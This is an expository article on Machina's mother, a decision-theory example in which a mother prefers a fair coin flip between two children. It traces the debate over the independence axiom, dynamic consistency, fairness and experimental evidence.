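# Machina's mother: the preference for a fair coin flip and the independence axiom

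## The independence axiom and the mother's coin flip, 1944 to 1989

Machina's mother is an example in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Mark Machina (1989) described a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail (Abby) and Benjamin (Ben). She does not mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather flip a fair coin to decide than give it outright to either one.

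Many people would share the mother's preference for a coin flip. On the usual description of her choice, however, this preference violates the independence axiom, one of the handful of conditions from which expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, follows. If she is reasonable, either the axiom is too strong or the usual description leaves something out. Economists also know her as Machina's Mom, a name Grant (1995) used in the subtitle of *Subjective Probability Without Monotonicity*.

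### Lotteries, utilities and the axiom

In the theory, an outcome is a description of what finally happens, such as "Abby gets the treat" or "Ben gets the treat." A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The fair flip is a lottery that gives each of these two outcomes a probability of one half. Handing the treat to Abby is also a lottery, a degenerate one in which a single outcome has probability 1, so the mother can rank all her options on one scale.

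John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a ranking has a simple numerical form. They stated their axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added the proof in the edition of 1947. In modern presentations the conditions are usually four. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Her preferences are transitive: if she prefers L to M and M to N, she prefers L to N. They are continuous, which roughly means that a very small change in the probabilities never makes her ranking jump. And they satisfy independence. Given all this, there is a function u that assigns a number, a utility, to every outcome, and the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. For a lottery p that yields outcomes x₁ to xₖ with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the expected utility is

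U(p) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₖu(xₖ).

The utility scale has no natural zero or unit. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the ranking. The formula uses probabilities only as weights, so it is linear in them. A half-chance of an outcome adds half of what the outcome would add if it were certain.

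That linearity comes from the independence axiom. Take any lotteries L, M and N and any probability α above 0, and write ≽ for "is at least as good as". Then

L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N.

The independence axiom requires that your preference or indifference between two lotteries stay the same when you mix each with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle of 1954 is a closely related condition for cases in which the probabilities are not given.

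The usual argument for the axiom is that the possible outcomes of a coin flip, unlike the goods in a shopping basket, never occur together. A shopper's preference between butter and jam may well depend on what else is in her basket, because she will eat the things together. But suppose that heads brings L or M, whichever you pick, and tails brings N in any case. Your pick makes no difference if the coin lands tails, and you don't get N if it lands heads, so N should not affect how you choose between L and M. The argument is good, but it assumes that what might have happened on the other side of the coin has no effect on what does happen.

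### How the coin flip breaks it

Let A be "Abby gets it" and B be "Ben gets it".

1. The mother is indifferent between A and B.
2. Mix each of them half and half with B. By independence she must be indifferent between ½A + ½B and ½B + ½B.
3. The first of these mixtures is the coin flip. In the second, Ben gets the treat whichever way the coin lands, so it is simply B.
4. She must therefore be indifferent between the coin flip and B. But she strictly prefers the flip.

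Calculating with utilities gives the same result. Since A and B are equally good, set u(A) = u(B) = 1. The fair flip is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as either gift. If the coin gives Abby a chance p, the sum is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1, which is 1 for every p, so a coin that favours Abby nine times in ten scores the same as a fair one. Setting both utilities to another number would also give every coin the same value.

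It is easy enough to write down a rule that does fit her. Let p be Abby's chance and let the mother rank her options by

V(p) = 1 + p(1 − p).

Either outright gift (p = 0 or p = 1) scores 1, the fair flip scores 1.25, and the nine-in-ten coin scores 1.09. The term p(1 − p) acts as a bonus for spreading the chance and is largest when the chances are equal. Because this term contains p², V is not linear in probability. No order-preserving change of scale can make it linear, because the rescaled V would still peak at the fair flip, whereas a straight line with equal ends is flat.

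V is one rule among many. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, draws a curve of the same general shape by adding the square root of one person's chance to the square root of the other's. The sum is 1 when either person is certain to get the good and about 1.41 when each has a half-chance, since a half-chance counts for about 0.71 of a certainty. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, propose this as the actual explanation of preferences like the mother's. They suggest that, for each child, a half-chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good, so dividing the chance between two children raises the total.

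They also separate what the options lead to from what chances they give, a distinction that makes the trouble easy to see. Applied to Abby and Ben:

| Option | If heads | If tails | Chances before the flip (Abby, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abby | Abby gets it | Abby gets it | 1, 0 |
| Give it to Ben | Ben gets it | Ben gets it | 0, 1 |
| Flip the coin | Abby gets it | Ben gets it | ½, ½ |

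The mother is indifferent between the outcomes in the heads column, and between those in the tails column. Her preference for the coin flip therefore also violates a condition weaker than independence, which Bradley and Stefánsson call State Dominance. It says that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the uncertainty turns out. The options differ only in the last column, where she cares about ex ante fairness, that is, equality in people's chances before the uncertainty is resolved.

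### A different case from Allais's

The best-known violation of the independence axiom is decades older. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices. In a common modern version, the first is between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options, so switching violates the axiom.

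People who switch are thinking about their own risk. They do not want to pass up a certain million and go home with nothing. The mother faces no such risk, because one of the children will get the treat whatever she does and she is equally content with either result. She cares about how the two children stand relative to each other.

John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility theory of 1982, one of the leading rivals to expected utility, can accommodate Allais's switchers because it lets an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes. It cannot accommodate the mother, because Quiggin's agent still respects dominance and values a lottery between two equally good outcomes exactly as much as either outcome. A theory has to give up more to accommodate her than to accommodate Allais's switchers.

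### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Machina's example has a forerunner in welfare economics. In 1955 John Harsanyi used the new theory of utility to argue for utilitarianism. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions. The first two are that each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility, and that the overall ranking, made from society's point of view, does too. The third is that the overall ranking respects unanimity: if a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the overall ranking is a sum of individual utilities, suitably scaled. Harsanyi took this to be the missing argument for adding up welfare, which Bentham and Mill had more or less assumed.

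Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi's second condition in a two-page comment in 1967. His example compares two policies for a society of two people. Under one, the first person gets a utility of 1 and the second gets 0. Under the other, a fair coin is flipped, and the first person gets 1 on heads and the second gets 1 on tails, with the other getting 0. The utilities always add up to 1, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the policies equal. Diamond thought the second policy was plainly better because it gives the second person a "fair shake". He was willing to accept the sure-thing principle for a person's own choices, but not for a society's choices on behalf of its members.

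Mongin and Pivato point out that Robert Strotz had published the same example, or close relatives of it, before Diamond, in 1958 and 1961, as a paradox about just income distribution. Amartya Sen, who later did much to make the example famous, objected at first that it depends on comparing how well off the two people are in absolute terms, whereas Harsanyi's sum needs only comparisons of gains and losses. Machina's version avoids this difficulty because it contains only the mother's own ranking of three options, so nobody has to measure the children's welfare.

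Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality", a phrase from his article's title. In his view, someone who chooses on behalf of society is still choosing under uncertainty, so the ordinary standards apply. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he counted the sure-thing principle among the "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions".

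As Sen soon noted, this begs the question, because the dispute is about what the ordinary standards are. The argument from the two sides of the coin does not settle the dispute for Harsanyi either. It is hard to see how the side that stays face down could matter to a gambler playing for herself. But Abby and Ben are both there whichever side comes up, and if Abby gets the treat, Ben may care a good deal whether he had a chance of it. One can reply that winning the treat in a fair flip is then a different outcome from simply being given it, but this defends the axiom by changing the list of outcomes. The talk of exemptions also fits Machina's case badly, because the mother is an individual, not a government or a welfare economist. If the axioms bind individuals, they bind her, which makes her a more awkward counterexample than Diamond's society was.

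Harsanyi wrote that critics who found his sum of utilities too insensitive to equality should give up the condition that ties the social ranking to individual preferences and keep the axioms of rational choice. This would not accommodate the mother's preference for the flip, because the proof above does not use the children's preferences. If her own ranking satisfies expected utility, she must still be indifferent between the flip and the gifts, even if that ranking has no link to what the children want.

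His more interesting reply was that Diamond had left out an earlier lottery, the "great lottery of life" that settled who would be the first person and who the second. If that lottery counts, the coin adds nothing, because anyone might have turned out to be the first person, and so the policy that always favours the first person also gives everyone an even chance. Mongin and Pivato call this argument sophisticated but think one can resist it. They cite a 2010 argument by Grant and colleagues that lotteries over who one will be need not obey the same axioms as lotteries over what one will get. A blunter objection is that if an imaginary draw before birth makes an outright gift to Abby fair to Ben, it makes any favouritism fair, however arbitrary, and nobody would accept that defence from a parent who gave every treat to the same child.

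Egalitarians have their own reason to hesitate over a coin toss. Mongin and Pivato take an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico in which one policy gives two people utilities of 3 and 1 for certain, while another tosses a coin to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The coin toss gives each person the same expected utility, 2, but doubles the gap between them once the coin has landed. Ex ante fairness therefore favours the coin, while ex post fairness, which looks at how people stand after some or all of the uncertainty is resolved, counts against it. The mother doesn't face this conflict, because one child goes without under all three of her options, but a parent who cared only about the final outcome would have no reason to flip a coin.

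### From Diamond's society to Machina's kitchen

Machina had already questioned the axiom as a standard of rationality in a 1981 article in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*, "'Rational' Decision Making versus 'Rational' Decision Modelling?", which included an example directed against it. Among philosophers, Broome (1985) cites the article alongside two pieces by Allais in *A mistaken argument against the expected utility theory of rationality*, and Sobel (1989) returns to it in *Machina and Raiffa on the independence axiom*. Later discussions by Karni and by Mongin and Pivato, however, trace the example of the mother to Machina's 1989 article.

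The latter regard Machina's mother as, in effect, Diamond's example, and credit Grant with noticing the match. They are right as far as the independence axiom is concerned, because both examples have the same options and the same violation. But Machina was writing about dynamic consistency, which means carrying out at each later step the plan that was judged best at the start, so he continued the story past the toss, when Ben, having lost, asks his mother to flip again.

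## Whether the mother should flip again: the debate since 1988

Once Abby has won the flip, Ben has a case for another. His mother said she would rather flip a coin than give the treat outright to Abby. Standing by the result now means giving Abby the treat outright, while flipping again would give each child a 50% chance of getting it. So if she meant what she said, it seems that she should flip again. But whoever loses the next flip can make the same argument, and if she always accepts it, she will never hand over the treat.

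In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) have the mother refuse a second flip by saying, "sorry kid, you had your chance," much as most parents would. But a theorem from the year before Machina's article implies that she can refuse only if she lets the past affect her choice, which many decision theorists think a rational agent should not do.

### Hammond's argument

Peter Hammond, an economist then at Stanford, published the theorem in 1988. He worked with decision trees, which are diagrams of choices spread over time. At some points in a tree the agent chooses, at others chance determines what happens, and each branch ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice point she might reach.

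An agent cannot violate the independence axiom if she meets three conditions. First, she is dynamically consistent, so she keeps to her original plan. Second, she judges a plan by the lottery it yields, multiplying the probabilities along each branch, a condition that Bradley and Stefánsson call Reduction. Third, she obeys decision-tree consequentialism, the rule that a choice may depend only on what can still happen, not on risks already run. This rule is different from the ethical doctrine that only consequences make acts right or wrong.

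To see why, suppose someone prefers L to M but prefers αM + (1 − α)N to αL + (1 − α)N. She faces a decision tree that begins with a coin flip whose chance of heads is α. On heads she chooses between L and M, and on tails she gets N.

1. Before the toss she compares the plans by their lotteries, so she plans to choose M if the coin lands heads.
2. The coin lands heads. All that lies ahead is a choice between L and M.
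3. By decision-tree consequentialism she chooses as if the tree began here. She prefers L, so she takes it and departs from her plan.

In the mother's case, L is another flip, M is Abby getting the treat, N is Ben getting it, and α is one half. Once Abby has won, the mother prefers another flip to giving Abby the treat. But before the first flip, she prefers to accept the result, because flipping again whenever Abby wins would reduce Abby's chance of getting the treat to a quarter.

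Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, state the theorem in much this form and add that, with continuity, the agent must maximize expected utility. Hammond's labels are slightly different. He uses "consistency" to mean that an agent must behave the same way in part of a tree as she would if that part stood alone, and "consequentialism" to mean that only the consequences matter, not the shape of the tree.

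In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), Hammond explained why he thought the result was so damaging to rival theories. Decision theorists usually treat an agent as choosing a strategy for every contingency once, at the start. In real decisions, agents can reconsider, and one who does not maximize expected utility may revise her plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The mother, for example, knew when she tossed the coin that one child would lose. Hammond was still developing the approach in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), more than thirty years after the theorem.

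### Machina's answer

Machina accepted that the mother should carry out her plan and that she should judge plans by their lotteries, but he rejected decision-tree consequentialism. He argued that the mother may take into account that Ben had a half-chance, even though it is now over. In words that Gul and Lantto quote, he described such a risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which does not make it irrelevant. He also objected that decision-tree consequentialism is the independence axiom applied to choices over time, so someone who already rejects the axiom has little reason to accept it in that form.

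The rule V(p) = 1 + p(1 − p), which fits the mother's preferences, shows what is wrong with Ben's argument. Ben counts Abby's chance from the moment after the first flip, so he compares a certainty, worth 1, with a fair flip, worth 1.25. His mother counts Abby's chance from the beginning:

| What the mother does | Abby's overall chance | V |
|---|---|---|
| Stands by the first flip | ½ | 1.25 |
| Flips again only if Abby wins | ½ × ½ = ¼ | 1.1875 |
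| Flips once more whoever wins | ½ | 1.25 |

Giving in to Ben makes the mother's plan worse by her own standards. Bradley and Stefánsson answer him the same way, pointing out that a second flip would leave the loser of the first flip with a three-in-four chance overall and the winner with one in four.

The last row of the table is a problem for this answer. If the mother would also have flipped again for Abby, the children's chances remain equal and V gives her no reason to refuse. Ben can plausibly say that Abby would have complained just as loudly and got her second flip. Machina's answer rules out one-sided reflips, but it does not explain why the first flip should settle the matter rather than the second or the fifth. If each flip were a slight nuisance, the mother would have a reason to stop at one. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation, from the philosopher Nissan-Rozen,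 that once Abby has won, the treat is hers and Ben no longer has a claim to it. That would rule out even-handed reflips as well, but it relies on what the mother owes Abby and not on the value of equal chances.

Gul and Lantto partly agreed with Machina. They thought a past risk might reasonably affect a choice if it left the agent disappointed or elated. But if the lottery she liked best at the start is still available and nothing new is on offer, she has neither lost nor gained anything, so it must be acceptable for her to choose that lottery again. They call this requirement weak consequentialism.

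By that standard Ben is right. After Abby's win, his mother can give Abby the treat or flip a fair coin. Both options were open to her at the start, and she liked the fair coin best. Gul and Lantto proved that, given dynamic consistency and some technical conditions, weak consequentialism is equivalent to betweenness, the condition that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. The mother violates betweenness by preferring the flip. In a footnote, they suggested that her concern for fairness arises because the prize is indivisible and is perhaps less relevant to a theory of rational behaviour under uncertainty. That is a poor reason for setting her aside, because conditions that are supposed to hold for every rational agent should hold for agents who care about fairness.

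### Resolute choice

In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, the philosopher Edward McClennen called an agent resolute if she keeps to a plan because it was the best plan, even when she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. The mother is resolute in this sense when she refuses Ben. A myopic mother does whatever looks best at the moment, so she flips, listens to Ben and flips again. A sophisticated mother who accepts decision-tree consequentialism foresees that she will give in. If she expects to give in every time, she may as well give the treat to one of the children now, or else find a way to stop herself from flipping again, such as asking a neighbour to carry out the flip.

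McClennen and Machina have similar ideas but explain the mother's refusal differently. On Machina's account, she has no temptation to resist, because her preferences after the flip already take into account the risk Ben ran. McClennen's resolute agent may be tempted to choose as if the flip had never happened and still keep to her plan.

In *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, Trautmann and Wakker (2010) apply the idea to fair procedures in general. They distinguish outcome fairness, which depends on what people end up with, from process fairness, which depends on what they could expect to get. In their example, a random device proposes how to split a pie between two people, and one of them, the responder, can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. The device is equally likely to offer her the whole pie or none of it. If it offers her none, a responder who cares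 only about equal outcomes might reject, since she loses nothing by it and both end up equal. A responder who cares about process accepts, because she had the same chance as the other person of getting the whole pie.

Trautmann and Wakker argue that when the two kinds of fairness differ, anyone who cares about process has to give up either decision-tree consequentialism or dynamic consistency. They think resolute choice can justify giving up consequentialism, but they expect many people to give up dynamic consistency instead, because people see the whole tree before the draw and only the actual result after it. They write that every parent of two or more children has seen a child accept a fair procedure and then reject its result. Organizations can help by committing people in advance, for instance with contracts that require an unattractive task this month in return for better ones later.

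### Following through at a cost

Ben's argument is easier to resist because his mother does not mind which child gets the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson consider a harder case, with three people, here called Rosa, Boris and Greta. The decision maker can give a good to Rosa, or she can toss a coin to decide between Boris and Greta. The toss reduces what the winner gets by a small amount, ε, so Rosa would get 1 but Boris or Greta would get only 1 − ε. If ε is small enough, a decision maker who wants to spread chances prefers the toss, which gives two people a half-chance each.

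If the coin lands in Boris's favour, giving him the good yields 1 − ε, while giving it to Rosa would yield 1. Since the toss can no longer distribute chances between them, giving the good to Rosa looks better. A sophisticated decision maker would foresee this, skip the toss and give the good to Rosa at once. But then nobody could use a coin to treat people fairly when doing so involved any loss. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people successfully use coins this way all the time.

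Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a chance of a good is worth something to the person who has it, whichever way the coin falls. The toss therefore benefited both Boris and Greta. Giving the good to Rosa afterwards would destroy those benefits, so following through is best even after the coin has landed. The decision maker can foresee this, so it is rational for her to toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson consider this an example of what Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice, in which an agent looks ahead like a sophisticated agent but ends up acting like a resolute one. On the ordinary description of the outcomes, she violates decision-tree consequentialism because a past benefit affects her choice. She can avoid the violation by including the chances in the description of the outcomes.

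A critic can reply that nothing the decision maker does now can change whether Boris and Greta had a chance. They had one if she tossed the coin in good faith, and they never did if she was always going to give the good to Rosa. Either way, her disposition when she tossed the coin is what mattered. That is a good reason to be the sort of person who follows through, but it may not give her a reason to follow through now.

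Bradley and Stefánsson could answer that a chance is worth having only if someone acts on the result, just as a raffle ticket is worthless if the organizer won't pay the winner. This is persuasive in Boris's case, since he won. It is less persuasive in Greta's, since she gets nothing whether the good goes to Boris or to Rosa, and she seems to lose nothing if the decision maker changes her mind. The best reason for following through may be that Boris now has a claim to the good, as on Nissan-Rozen's account. The critic's objection doesn't defeat this reason, because the claim exists in the present.

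Bradley and Stefánsson do not extend their defence to the gamblers in Allais's example. Suppose that such a gambler learns, before choosing, that she is not in the 89 per cent of cases where her choice makes no difference. She can now take a certain million, or a gamble that will probably bring five million but may bring nothing. If she wants to avoid risk, she can do so now by taking the million, whatever risks she ran before. They conclude that she should plan on taking it from the start, and stop judging plans only by their lotteries. They think Machina's answer, which he offered on behalf of everyone who departs from expected utility, suits the mother much better than the gambler.

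### How many people choose the coin

Most people say they would do as the mother does. Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013), in *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods*, asked 56 people to imagine being a mother with two children and one candy, and about 95 per cent chose the coin toss. They asked another 101 people to imagine that the candy was green and that only one of the children liked green candies best. Although this gives the mother a reason to favour that child, 67 per cent still chose the coin.

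Fewer people choose a coin when their own money is at stake. In the main experiment, in Munich, one person in each pair could take €7.50 and leave the other with nothing, give them both €5, or let a computer pick one of these two divisions with equal probability. Twenty-eight per cent chose the random draw. Some of them might have been indifferent, so Sandroni and colleagues ran a version in which randomizing cost each person 10 cents, and 21 per cent still chose it. Twenty-five per cent randomized when choosing between keeping a euro and giving it to the German Red Cross, but only 6 per cent did when choosing between money and a coffee mug.

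These results fit the view that the mother's preference is about fairness rather than risk in general. In the main experiment, 35 per cent of the deciders violated expected utility in a hypothetical version of Allais's example, but only one of them had also chosen to randomize. The sample was small, however, with 46 deciders.

### How many keep to the result

In 2010 Trautmann and Wakker knew of no experiment that had looked for dynamic inconsistency in judgments of fairness, such as wanting to flip the coin again after seeing the result. Trautmann and van de Kuilen later ran one, reported in *Process fairness, outcome fairness, and dynamic consistency*, and some of their players revised their choices once the uncertainty was over. But Andreoni and colleagues point out that each player had a selfish interest in the result, which makes the revisions hard to interpret.

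Andreoni and colleagues removed that interest. Across all versions of their experiment, 702 people at the University of California, San Diego, divided lottery tickets between pairs of poor households in Kenya. Each task had twenty tickets. A computer had already allocated ten, usually unequally, and the subject allocated the other ten. One ticket then won, and the household that held it received $10 through GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor families. Subjects saw photographs of the families but did not know which was household A and which was household B.

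In one round the computer gave all ten of its tickets to B, so a subject who wanted equal chances overall had to give all ten of hers to A. If the winning ticket was one of hers, she was told so and unexpectedly allowed to divide her tickets again. A had then in effect won the flip, and splitting the tickets five and five amounted to flipping again. The reflip was one-sided because she could not redivide the computer's tickets when one of those won. A subject who always revised in this way would cut A's overall chance to a quarter, just as Abby's falls when her mother gives in to Ben.

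Most subjects did revise. In the version where they had seen only choices made before the draw, they changed 67.6 per cent of their allocations in that round and 68.3 per cent over the four rounds that allowed revisions. Across the four main versions, subjects first equalized the households' overall chances and then switched to an equal split of their own tickets in 44.3 per cent of cases. They equalized the overall chances and kept that choice, as the mother does, in only 17.2 per cent.

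One explanation is that people are dynamically inconsistent and would rather not be, in which case they should want to rule out second thoughts in advance. When Andreoni and colleagues offered 72 subjects that option, they preferred commitment 40.6 per cent of the time and flexibility 30.2 per cent of the time, and were otherwise indifferent. The overall result modestly favours the explanation, which also implies that people who revise their choices should be the ones who want commitment. Instead, subjects who had never revised in earlier rounds chose it more than 65 per cent of the time, perhaps to avoid entering the same answer twice. Those who had twice moved from equal overall chances to an equal split chose it only 17 per cent of the time, and chose flexibility more than half the time.

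Another 46 subjects had to say before the draw what they would want done if one of their own tickets won. In 57 per cent of cases they chose to split those tickets equally, and in 16 per cent they kept the overall chances equal. Most of these plans gave the households unequal chances overall, although the subjects had usually just chosen allocations that made the chances equal. Some subjects, when asked why they had revised, wrote "Same as before". Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people most commonly follow a simple rule of treating the households alike, and apply it to whichever tickets can still win.

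People who follow this rule violate a different assumption of Hammond's argument than the mother does. They look only at what can still happen and do what they planned, but they do not judge the plan by the lottery it yields. This may be a considered view or a failure to multiply the probabilities. Andreoni and colleagues do not settle which, though they found a similar pattern in a simpler task where a coin flip decided between two divisions of a cash prize.

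Revising the decision may also have been easier for the experiment's subjects than it would be for the mother. They knew the families only from photographs and had promised them nothing. The mother flips her coin in front of both children, who understand what it is for, and Abby will object if her mother flips again. People may well keep to the result of a flip more often when they have to face the winner.

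## Two replies since the 1990s: describe the outcomes more finely, or give up the axiom

Suppose the mother gives Abby the treat without flipping a coin. Ben can complain that this was unfair, which he could not do if he had lost a fair flip. The philosopher John Broome used that difference to defend the independence axiom in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and in several papers of the same period. Abby eats the treat either way, but her brother is treated unfairly only when there is no flip. Broome concluded that these are two different outcomes, and that the usual description of the example wrongly treats them as one.

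### Unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome's description has four outcomes, because each child can get the treat by a fair flip or without one. If the mother assigns a utility of 10.1 to either child getting it by a fair flip and 10 to either child getting it without one, the flip is worth ½ × 10.1 + ½ × 10.1 = 10.1 and an outright gift is worth 10, so she maximizes expected utility by flipping. The proof that she violates the axiom fails because it requires the flip to be a half-and-half mixture of the two outright gifts, and on the finer description it is a mixture of the other two outcomes.

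The reply needs an account of why a flip is fairer. Broome's theory, as Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, is based on claims. A claim is a reason for giving someone a good that amounts to a duty owed to that person. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims must be satisfied equally. It does not require satisfying them at all, so a mother who threw the treat away would be perfectly fair to both children. If she wants one of them to enjoy it, she cannot satisfy their claims equally, but she can give them equal chances, which Broome called "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". A lottery is therefore less fair than throwing the treat away, but fairer than simply giving it to one child. Piller mentions children who would rather miss a family outing than let a sibling win the draw for where to go, and on Broome's theory missing the outing is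 the fairer outcome.

The figures above follow, for example, if the treat is worth 10.2 whoever eats it, and unfairness subtracts 0.2 from the value of an outright gift and 0.1 from that of a flip. Throwing the treat away involves no unfairness but is worth 0, so the mother flips.

Other writers apply the same idea to public policy. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, discusses Brighton and Hove's use of a lottery to allocate school places, which caused a public outcry. He defends lotteries on the ground that an equal chance stands in for an equal claim.

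### What may count as a different outcome

Describing outcomes more finely can accommodate many preferences besides the mother's. A biased coin needs outcomes of its own, such as "Abby gets it by a coin that favoured her nine times in ten". If the utility of either child's winning is 10 + 0.4p(1 − p), where p is Abby's chance, then the fair flip has an expected utility of 10.1, the nine-in-ten coin 10.036 and a gift 10. The same method works for any ranking of coins. If we write the chance into each outcome and assign whatever utilities the ranking needs, the agent maximizes expected utility. The axiom therefore forbids nothing if every difference may go into the outcomes. Even a mother who loved coins that favoured Abby seven times in ten and detested all others would satisfy it.

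Broome saw that the problem extends to the other axioms. In "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993) he described Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. These preferences are circular, and so violate transitivity, unless staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

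Broome proposed counting outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Unfairness to Ben is such a difference, but the year stamped on the coin is not, so a mother who insisted on a coin from a leap year would still violate the axiom. Applying this rule requires someone to judge which preferences are reasonable. Followers of David Hume reject such judgments because they think reason cannot determine what people should want. Broome thought they had to accept some, because without them even transitivity would rule nothing out.

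*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) resists this conclusion. It holds that the standard theory presupposes a description that already captures whatever matters to the agent, and that the theory does not cover whether this description is legitimate. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, is more critical of attempts to rescue the axioms, including transitivity, by describing outcomes more finely.

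Wolfgang Schwarz gives a more relaxed answer in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Many good scientific theories rule out nothing by themselves and become testable only with background assumptions. If we assume that players in a world chess tournament want to win and can see the board, we can tell when a move does not serve their aims. Likewise, if the mother has shown that she cares about equal chances and about nothing else in the procedure, she can still make choices that fail to maximize her expected utility.

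That is a fair defence of the theory as a tool for explaining behaviour. It is a weaker defence of the axiom as a standard of rationality, since an agent who seems to violate it can always cite an unusual desire. Broome's restriction prevents this, but whether the mother violates the axiom then depends on the moral question of whether a flip really does treat Ben more fairly.

### Does a coin make the choice fairer?

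In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning discusses a rescuer who can save only one of two people with equal claims. Many philosophers think the rescuer must hold a lottery, but Henning argues that none has shown why.

Henning argues against the idea of surrogate satisfaction by imagining several hungry people and a single can of food. If someone hands out can openers before deciding who gets the can, everybody has reason to want an opener. But it would be cruel to console the losers by telling them that at least they have openers. A chance may similarly be valuable as a means of getting the good, but worthless once someone else has the good. He also compares a lottery with a rescuer who has already written down one of the two names. If you think the name is as likely to be yours as the other person's, you have no reason to pay for a lottery instead. Your prospect of survival is one half either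 way, and adding something for "the chance" would count that prospect twice.

Henning argues that a lottery is not the only way to keep out bad motives such as racism or favouritism. The rescuer could save whoever blinks next or has the next birthday, although the two people's chances would then be unequal, or could simply pick one of them. A captain with no coin on board can surely still act rightly. Henning admits that the lottery appeals to him too, but he suspects that people confuse equal probabilities with equal opportunities, and want to believe that they can make a tragic choice less tragic. He concludes that Harsanyi may have been right to be indifferent between Diamond's two policies.

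The examples of the can openers and the piece of paper show that a chance is not an extra benefit to someone who cares only about being rescued. Ben may still have a complaint, since a person can be treated unfairly without having worse prospects. Picking is also easier to defend in a single rescue of strangers than in a family. If a mother simply picks, and happens to pick Abby five days in a row, she may have no bias, but most people would still think she owed Ben something.

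Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, uses repeated cases to argue that a chance counts for something even for someone who loses. If one person had a chance last time, that seems a reason to give the next chance to someone else. Those who think a lottery only expresses equal respect cannot explain this, because on their view the loser has received nothing. Unlike Broome, Lazenby thinks fairness in chances should matter only when the options are equally fair in who actually gets the good. This still supports the mother's preference for a coin flip, because neither child has the stronger claim.

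There are also reasons to flip that do not involve fairness. Henning accepts that a lottery can end an argument or relieve someone of a hard choice, and a mother might flip so that Ben does not think Abby is her favourite. In that case the outright gift has a worse outcome because it leaves Ben hurt, and expected utility theory can accommodate her preference. A test of this explanation is whether she would still flip if the children could never learn how she had decided. Andreoni and colleagues' subjects usually equalized the chances of Kenyan households they knew only from photographs, so appearances are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Someone convinced by Henning can still approve of a mother who flips to keep the peace, but on Broome's principle a mother who would flip even in secret needs fairness as a reason.

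### Flips that cannot happen

Describing outcomes more finely also undermines the theorem that was supposed to justify expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent can rank every lottery over her outcomes. They measured an outcome's utility by finding a lottery between a better outcome and a worse one that the agent likes just as much as that outcome. If the outcomes include "Abby gets it without a flip" and "Ben gets it without a flip", the agent must be able to rank a lottery that gives each a probability of one half. But that lottery is itself a flip, so it can't give either child the treat without one.

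As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, such a lottery is logically impossible, and we can hardly expect the mother to have a view about it. If her ranking leaves it out, she violates completeness. If the theory drops impossible lotteries, most of the other axioms become implausible, because they require mixtures that no longer exist. Savage's theory has a similar problem, because it allows any outcome to go with any state of the world. The figures 10.1 and 10 still fit the mother's choices, but the theorem no longer shows that a rational agent must have such figures.

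Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, and Ethan Bolker, a mathematician, developed a version of the theory in the 1960s that does without these lotteries. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, recommended it to economists. In this version an agent ranks propositions, and combines them with the word "or" where the older theories use a lottery. If A and B cannot both be true, then

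U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The probabilities are the agent's own, and nobody has to imagine a device that changes them. Suppose the children's father shares the mother's values and learns that she gave the treat to one of the children without flipping a coin, but not which one. The proposition "Abby got it without a flip or Ben got it without a flip" is possible, and it is worth 10 to him whichever child he thinks more likely to have got it. The news that she flipped a coin is worth 10.1. This is a different proposition, so no rule requires the two to be equally good.

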